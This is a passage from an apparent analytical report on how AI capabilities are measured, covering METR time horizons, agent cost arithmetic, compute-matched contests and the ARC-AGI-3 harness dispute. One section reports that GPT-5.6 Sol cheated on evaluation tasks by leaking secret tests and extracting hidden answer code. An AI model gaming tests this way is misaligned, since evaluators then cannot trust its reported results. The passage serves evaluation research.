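"Half the time" can also mean two things. A model might have an even chance of success on every task of a given length, or it might always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, was in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

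### How precise the horizons are

METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

In March, METR (2026) checked how much its own modelling choices mattered. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon paradoxically fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

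Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, so the drop probably shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help, and 80 per cent of these estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are more likely to be too high than too low, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

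Errors in human times don't necessarily distort the trend. If every listed time were twice the true one, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bias that affected only long tasks could still change the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest professionals, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

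The method also leaves out people's failures, much as ARC-AGI-3's baseline leaves out players who got stuck. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that testers should compare an AI's reliability with people's actual reliability at each task length, because people also fail more often on long tasks. If people finish 40 per cent of 30-hour tasks and an AI finishes 45 per cent, the AI is more reliable than they are, but its 50 per cent horizon is still below 30 hours. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

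A tenfold increase in horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid growth in earlier models' horizons may have come from crossing this range.

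### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It published results on a new, harder set in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

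The human times matter even more for these longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as ones "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. If those estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 30 hours could easily take 8 hours or 120. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a general tendency to overestimate would not. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence that models can do much longer tasks than they could in 2025, but weaker evidence against a true figure of 15 or 50 hours.

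Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but it is difficult to calculate a horizon in hours for these tasks because they have no clear line between a pass and a failure.

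Time horizons vary widely between subjects, even when answers are easy to check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks, adding a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. In some domains, AI could still replace people only on tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. METR expected horizons in those domains to grow exponentially too, but from a much lower starting point.

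The biggest gap may be between test tasks and everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. One extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

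The 26.7 hours is a prediction from models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not a measurement by METR, so part of the gap could be an error in the conversion. Employees may also give an AI vague or impossible tasks, which METR's designers try to avoid. Such tasks especially affect results at high reliability thresholds, because if more than 20 per cent of short requests are impossible, even a perfect system can't reach 80 per cent on them. The comparison is still a strong reason not to treat a horizon on clean software tasks as the length of job that a company can hand over.

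### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

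| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating runs matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes, and 50 per cent (3/6) if METR drops them. The horizon from the same ten attempts is then below 16 hours, above 16 hours or exactly 16 hours, respectively.

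Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the claim is that a model completes tasks within the rules. But it can underestimate what the model can do, because a model that used a shortcut might have solved the task legitimately if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, those attempts would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

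METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The cheating rate may also depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks, so a different set-up could have given a different horizon even under the standard rule.

### Human time as a measure of help

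The time people take on a task can be used to measure both what an AI can do alone and how much it helps them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

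This comparison doesn't need a pass mark and works even when a person does part of the job. However, it covers only one task and compares a newer model with an older one, not with working without AI. At a wage of $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved would be worth $360. The newer model would save money overall if it cost less than $360 more to run.

### The cost of one correct result

A time horizon doesn't include the price of the AI's work or of its failures. Suppose an AI agent costs $20 per attempt, a person's check of each result costs $50, and the agent succeeds half the time. The cost per success is the expected spending, including failed attempts and checking, for one correct result:

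cost per success = (cost of attempt + cost of check) / success rate

This is ($20 + $50)/0.5 = $140, because an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. A person who earns $100 an hour and needs four hours costs $400, so the agent is much cheaper. If the agent succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, it needs ten attempts on average and costs $700 per success. The agent and the person cost the same when the agent's success rate is $70/$400, or 17.5 per cent.

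Checking accounts for most of the agent's cost in this example. Even if the attempts were free, checking would cost $500 per correct result at a 10 per cent success rate, which is still more than the person costs. If software could check the results for free, the agent would cost $200 per correct result, much less than the person. A cheaper way to check answers may therefore matter more than a price cut from an AI company.

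The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a second has the same chance of success as the first, but GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that they are not. For example, an agent might always succeed on a third of tasks, never succeed on another third, and succeed half the time on the rest. Its overall success rate would be 50%. But after one failure, there would be a two-thirds chance that the task is one it can never do, so a second attempt would have only a 1/6 chance of working. That attempt would cost $70 and save 1/6 × $400 = $67 on average, so handing the task to a person would be slightly cheaper.

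The expected cost of completing the task is then $70 + 0.5 × $400 = $270. This is still less than $400 but nearly twice the $140 that the simple formula gives. Running the agent until it succeeds would cost far more, because on a third of the tasks it would never stop.

Checking also has to be reliable. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. With a success rate of 10 per cent, each attempt has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent chance of acceptance. The cost per accepted result falls from $700 to $70/0.19, or about $368, which makes the agent look cheaper than the person, but 47 per cent of the accepted results are wrong. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge would distort a cost estimate in this way, because it passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's freelance work as human evaluators did.

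Mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them, for instance if an agent deletes files while trying to fix a program. If each failure causes $300 of damage on average, the cost at a 50 per cent success rate becomes ($70 + 0.5 × $300)/0.5 = $440, and the person is cheaper again. At a 10 per cent success rate, it becomes $3,400.

The comparison is also unfair to the AI if it assumes that people never fail. Four hours is the time taken by people who finished, so a fair estimate has to include the wages paid for failed attempts. If the person succeeds 80 per cent of the time and checking their work also costs $50, a correct result costs ($400 + $50)/0.8, or about $560.

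### What happens as tasks get longer

The cost of paying a person rises in proportion to the length of a task. An agent's cost per success rises faster because its success rate also falls as tasks get longer. How much faster depends on how steeply the success rate falls. METR's logistic curve declines slowly on long tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has proposed a different model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, so its success rate halves with every additional time horizon.

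This example assumes that an agent has a four-hour horizon and that the costs of each attempt and each check rise in proportion to task length. It sets the logistic curve's *β* to 0.6, close to the value that METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

| Task length | Person | Agent, logistic curve | Agent, constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $140 | $140 |
| 8 hours | $800 | about $350 | $560 |
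| 16 hours | $1,600 | about $920 | $4,480 |

At 16 hours, the agent costs a little over half as much as the person on one curve and nearly three times as much on the other. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either curve. If the risk of failure were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6 puts it at about a tenth, which suggests that the success rate falls more gradually than a constant risk would imply. But METR also tried other reasonable curves. Some lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent, and some doubled their 80 per cent horizons. Together, these changes would bring the ratio close to a third.

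### Are agents getting more expensive relative to people?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether longer horizons came from better models or heavier spending. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50 per cent horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If an agent's horizon is three hours and a task of that length costs $30 to run, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

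Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the budget for each task. Extra money lengthens the horizon a lot at first, then less and less. He calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the model's "sweet spot". For example, a hypothetical agent that reaches a horizon of 10 minutes with $1, an hour with $3 and 90 minutes with $30 has hourly costs of $6, $3 and $20, so its sweet spot among these budgets is $3. METR's headline horizons come from the flat part of the curve, where extra spending achieves little.

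| Model | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near its longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45 minutes) | $120 (2 hours) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5 hours) |

A human software engineer on the same chart cost $120 an hour at best. GPT-5's total cost rose from about $10 for a 45-minute horizon to $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that agents in practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models, estimated from the older o1, could be several times too high.

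A 2026 reanalysis of METR's individual runs reached the opposite conclusion, finding that successful attempts at tasks near a model's 50 per cent horizon typically cost about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share hadn't risen as models improved. GPT-5's median cost for a successful attempt at a task of one to two hours was $1.29, whereas under Ord's method GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

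The gap arises because Ord's budgets limit spending on each task. A model may reach a 1.6-hour horizon only when the limit is high enough for it to complete some four-hour tasks, because those successes shift the fitted curve to the right. Dividing the cost of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours then overstates the hourly cost. In the reanalysis, this made costs between 9 and 64 times higher than the median for successful attempts. Because the error varies so much, it could also create a false trend.

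The reanalysis also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a set share of the human cost. With limits between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as the horizon without a cost limit. This is strong evidence that higher AI spending per hour of human work does not explain most of the progress on METR's tasks.

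The 3 per cent figure still underestimates what a company would pay. It covers only successful attempts, and models may succeed mainly on cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the median costs noticeably for o1 and o3, but not for most other models. The figures also rely on approximate prices and leave out the cost of checking the models' work, which METR's software does automatically.

The four-hour job costs $400 when a person does it, and an AI attempt at 3 per cent of that costs $12. If each attempt costs $50 to check and half of the attempts succeed, each success costs $124, of which $100 is for checking. At Ord's hourly cost for GPT-5 at its longest horizon, an attempt would cost $480 and a success $1,060, with the same checking cost and success rate. Ord's method probably overstates the cost of a typical attempt, so for work that a person has to inspect, the cost of checking is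 likely to matter more than the cost of the AI.

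## Matching compute, tools and memory

The cost of a correct answer depends on how much a tester lets an AI spend, and so does the AI's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores for a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on the same 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The only difference was the budget. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

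| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in all | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | about $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The larger budget allowed about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. Each solved puzzle cost about $35 with the smaller budget. The larger budget led to about 12 more solved puzzles, at roughly $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the score of 87.5 per cent means little unless the cost is reported with it.

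Compute explains only part of o3's result. ARC Prize argued that nobody could have reached these scores by spending more on GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

### What testers can hold equal

In a matched-compute comparison, testers give the contestants the same computing budget or report their scores across a range of budgets. Testers can match other resources instead, and each choice suits a different kind of contestant.

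| Matched resource | What can still differ | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute used during the test | Methods that learn a lot from little training |
| Inference compute | Compute used in training | Small models, which can make more attempts |
| Tokens | Compute and price per token | Large models, which use more compute for each token |
| Money | Speed, and the discounts behind a price | Whoever has the lowest price or wage |
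| Wall-clock time | Number of copies working in parallel | AI systems that can run many copies |
| Actions | Thinking between actions | Systems that think for a long time before they act |

In the o3 runs, the gap between the two budgets depends heavily on the unit. The larger budget used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many of the attempts ran in parallel. The cost in money also changes with prices, and ARC Prize has recalculated it twice for the same runs using newer prices.

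Most contests match only the resources that systems use during the test. Under ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions, a system can cost at most $10,000 to run and must finish in under 12 hours, but it can use a model that cost any amount to train. That suits a buyer, who doesn't pay for the training separately, but not someone comparing learning methods, because a better method with a small training budget could lose to a worse one with a large budget.

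Finding a fair unit for comparing people with AI is even harder. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. But its best-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Testers beat 42 per cent of the public games they tried, so a human win would cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

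ARC Prize also compares costs by energy use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so powering one for a single game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. This is a poor match for an AI company's price, which also has to cover hardware and staff. The electricity used by Astra's chips would be a closer match, but ARC Prize doesn't report it.

### When score curves cross

Even after choosing a unit, testers can get different winners at different budgets. Here are two invented systems:

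| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 45% |
| $100 | 55% | 70% |

A is better at $1 and $10, and B is better at $100. If the scores rise evenly each time the budget doubles, the curves cross at about $18. Either system could look like the clear winner, depending on which budget a tester picked.

In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that testers can report the raw score at some reasonable budget if extra spending hardly changes the scores. If extra spending keeps raising them, testers need a measure that includes spending. A's curve is nearly flat after $10, so a score of 50 per cent describes A fairly well, but no single score describes B.

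Evaluators can compare such curves by fixing the budget and comparing scores, or by fixing the score and comparing the budgets needed to reach it. The two methods can give very different impressions. System A gains only 5 points between $10 and $100, so a rival that scored 55 per cent for $10 would be 5 points better by the first method and ten times as efficient by the second.

For problems where the aim is to keep improving a solution, METR (2026) measures an agent's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes as the point where agents become more expensive than humans. On NanoGPT, a long-running public effort to train a small language model faster, some agents had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars. People had put in an estimated $250,000 of work, so the agents were competitive for only a small part of it. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8,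 which newer models have since overtaken.

### Earlier contests in which people overtook AI

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Whether AI systems or human experts score higher on it depends on how much time they get. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when given 32 hours.

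The curves crossed partly because people start slowly. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives median human scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight on five of the seven problems. Four times as much time raised the score more than fivefold. People may need most of the first two hours to understand the problem and the code.

An AI can also split its time across several separate attempts and keep the best one. A person can't do this in the same way, because they would remember the first attempt when they started again. With this method, Lifland and Jurkovic put the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system of early 2025, at about 0.6. The method also requires some way to tell which attempt is best, and many real projects don't have one.

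*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also found that people overtook a model after a slower start. The task was to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper without seeing the original code. Graders checked each attempt against a detailed list of requirements, which one of the original paper's authors helped to write. OpenAI's o1 took an early lead over people who had, or were studying for, PhDs in machine learning, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On three papers, the people scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1.

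The people and o1 had nearly the same instructions and usually the same type of graphics processor (GPU), but two differences favoured the people. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the test partly compared AI alone with people using AI. Their score was also the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's was an average over three runs.

The people also had more time than o1 (48 hours rather than 36), but this probably mattered little. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, raising o1's limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its score only from 24.4 to 26.0 per cent.

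### Equal budgets that go unused

Two contestants given the same budget may use different amounts of it. Most of the models tested on PaperBench often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues so tried a second harness, which kept the 12-hour limit but removed the option to stop early and prompted the model to work in small steps.

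| Model | Free to stop early | Made to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the three models with the first harness, but o1 was the best with the second. Starace and colleagues suspect that the second harness's prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if the only change had been removing the option to stop.

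Newer agents have the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check at any moment how many tokens and how much compute and time they had left. Both runs still used less than half of the token budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left.

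When an agent stops early, some testers tell it to carry on. According to the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, another test of AI research skills, someone did this each time GPT-5.5 stopped early. This is reasonable when testing what a model can do with supervision, but if the claim is about working alone, stopping too soon is a weakness and should lower the score. Either way, it helps to report how much of the budget each contestant used.

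### TasteVal: the same GPU hours and the same coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a contest that matches people and AI more closely and gets a different result. It measures "experimental research taste", or how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight new machine-learning problems to 20 AI models and 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

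The experts and the models described each experiment in words to a coding agent, which wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU and sent back a report. The coding agent was always Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The experts couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

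The main score fixes the result and compares the compute needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores, and count the weaker attempt as having used all 40 hours. If a model takes 20 hours to match the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never matches the expert's final score, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

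They also report a performance multiplier, which compares only the final results, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
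| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' GPU time, but its final results were only 14 per cent better. These results are consistent if progress slows late in an attempt, because even a small improvement then takes many GPU hours. The choice of measure also changes the apparent speed of AI progress. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

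Unlike in the earlier contests, the experts don't seem to catch up when given more time. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended sooner, and Opus 5.5's multiplier was between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit from 10 to 40 GPU hours. They saw no clear sign that a longer limit would put the experts ahead. Newer models are also less prone to getting stuck. After 30 GPU hours, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. But PaperBench also required people and models to write the code, so the two contests measure different skills.

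The comparison favors the experts in one respect. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted, while a model's score is an average over six attempts per problem. A model as good as the typical expert would therefore have a multiplier below 1.

Tokens and money weren't matched. The GPU clock stops while a researcher thinks, so a model can generate any number of tokens within the 120 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly because of wages.

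Opus 5.5 could probably do better with 32 times as much money. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a smaller increase in spending on the older Opus 5.0 by making it think for longer between experiments. This raised the cost by 53 per cent and the compute multiplier by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no gain. Someone could instead spend the expert's $9,123 on 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 and keep the best, but those attempts could use 32 times as many GPU hours, in which case compute would no longer be matched.

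Using a fixed coding agent could have held the models back, since they never saw the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the coding agent's job as well as its own. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent, so using the agent made no detectable difference for that model. They didn't repeat the check for models from other companies, which might work less smoothly with a coding agent made by Anthropic.

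The problems are also tidier than real research. Researchers in TasteVal can get a score for each attempted solution within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so it is unclear whether they would have coped better.

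### A definition with the budget built in

TasteVal leaves out coding and tests the choice of experiments. Lifland and Jurkovic's "superhuman coder" does the opposite. They defined it for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. A superhuman coder is an AI system that meets all of these conditions at the company that develops it:

- It can do any coding task involved in AI research, in any researcher's area of expertise. Deciding which experiments to run doesn't count.
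- The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers.
- Each copy finishes tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- All the copies together use no more than 5 per cent of the company's compute.

Suppose a company has 500 research engineers and 200,000 AI chips. It would need to run 15,000 copies of the AI on 10,000 of those chips, or two thirds of a chip per copy. Each copy would have to finish in one hour a task that takes the company's best engineer 30 hours. Together, the copies would do as much coding as 450,000 such engineers (15,000 × 30).

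This is much more precise than "better than human programmers" because it specifies a comparison group, a speed and a budget. A model that could match the best engineer only by using a hundred chips would not qualify. Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimates were that getting from human cost and speed to the required level would take another six or seven months at the 2024 rate of progress.

Under this definition, whether a model passes also depends on the company. If the company above doubled its chips to 400,000 and hired nobody, each copy could use twice as much compute, and a model that had narrowly failed might now pass. If it doubled its engineering staff instead, the same model might fail again. This suits the definition's purpose of forecasting how much AI will speed up a particular company's research, but it is awkward for describing a model. The definition doesn't list test tasks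 either, so a tester would still have to sample them.

### The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness

Budgets limit how much a model can do, and the harness determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. The biggest argument about harnesses in 2026 was over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

ARC Prize first tested models with almost no harness. The model saw the game and a five-sentence prompt, and the text of each reply carried over to the next turn. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this choice with an experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

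The result is good evidence that a harness can contain its designers' solutions. Part of the 97.1 per cent is presumably due to the people who built the harness, and their ideas didn't help on a game that needed different ones. But the experiment used harnesses that people built for these games, so it doesn't show that a general feature, such as a better memory, would also fail to carry over.

OpenAI objected in July that the official harness gave its models a poor memory. GPT-5.6 Sol does most of its thinking in private messages before it replies. The harness discarded these after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

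OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its products ChatGPT and Codex. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private messages from one action to the next. "Compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With these settings, the model no longer had to work out each game afresh before every move. Its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

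OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as customers, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning will seem less capable than it is when that reasoning is unavailable. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since the post also recommends its newer programming interface to developers. Still, neither setting contains any information about the games, so it is hard to call them coaching.

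ARC Prize argues that a common harness makes models comparable. If each company brings its own memory software, a higher score could come from the model or from the software. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute that was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the common harness would not have given the two models the same memory.

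ARC Prize's Chollet then said that software designed for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed. He said general settings available to every customer are allowed, even though they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The Decoder's headline comparison also uses scores from different sets of games, so it doesn't establish which model was better. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent was for the public games, while Opus 5's official 30.2 per cent was for the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has described the public games both as easier, in *ARC-AGI-3*, and as harder, in its current testing policy. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, so the public set was easier at least for that model.

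### What GPT-6 Astra's two scores cost

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness, where only written notes carry over, and the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's two memory settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
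| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The better memory mattered more than the reasoning setting. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

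Astra's highest Standard score came from its cheapest Standard run, whereas o3's higher score had cost 170 times as much as its lower one. With the adapter, each increase in Astra's reasoning setting lowered the total cost. This is probably because a model that can work out a game finishes it in a few moves, while one that can't keeps making moves, and adding to the cost, until the benchmark stops it. Testers therefore need to measure spending instead of inferring it from the reasoning setting, since a "low" setting can cost more than a higher one.

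Limiting both harnesses to the same budget wouldn't have closed the gap either, since every adapter run was cheaper than every Standard run. ARC Prize's policy caps semi-private runs at $10,000 each, and all twelve of these runs cost more than that.

ARC Prize still argues for the Standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The harness supplies all the information a solution requires, and a capable enough model could write itself better notes. The counterargument is that ARC Prize's human testers could remember why they had made their last move without writing it down, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize measured the human baseline.

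ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

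Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour testing the whole system, so on their view PRO-LONG is a legitimate way to test Astra. But the human baseline would have to change, because their rule about equal tools would require testers to give the human players a computer and let them write programs too.

The Standard harness is best for comparing models when each has to manage its own notes through the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays when it uses the memory features its maker sells with it, which is more useful to a customer. A test with code tools shows what the whole system can do, and a low score there would be stronger evidence of a real limit than a low score in the Standard harness.

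The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness, but about 2 points behind when both probably used the Provider Adapter. The second comparison is weak evidence of which model is stronger, because both scores are so close to the maximum. The Standard harness can still separate the models, but part of the difference it measures is how well each one performs after losing its own reasoning.

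## Testing for a world model

One natural explanation for GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is that it had a world model, an internal representation of each game that it could use to predict the results of its actions. That explanation combines three claims: the system could predict those results, it represented the game internally, and it used that representation to choose its actions. One of these can be true of a system without the others. A printed tide table predicts tides well but contains nothing that corresponds to the moon, and a passenger may know every street in a city but let the driver choose the route.

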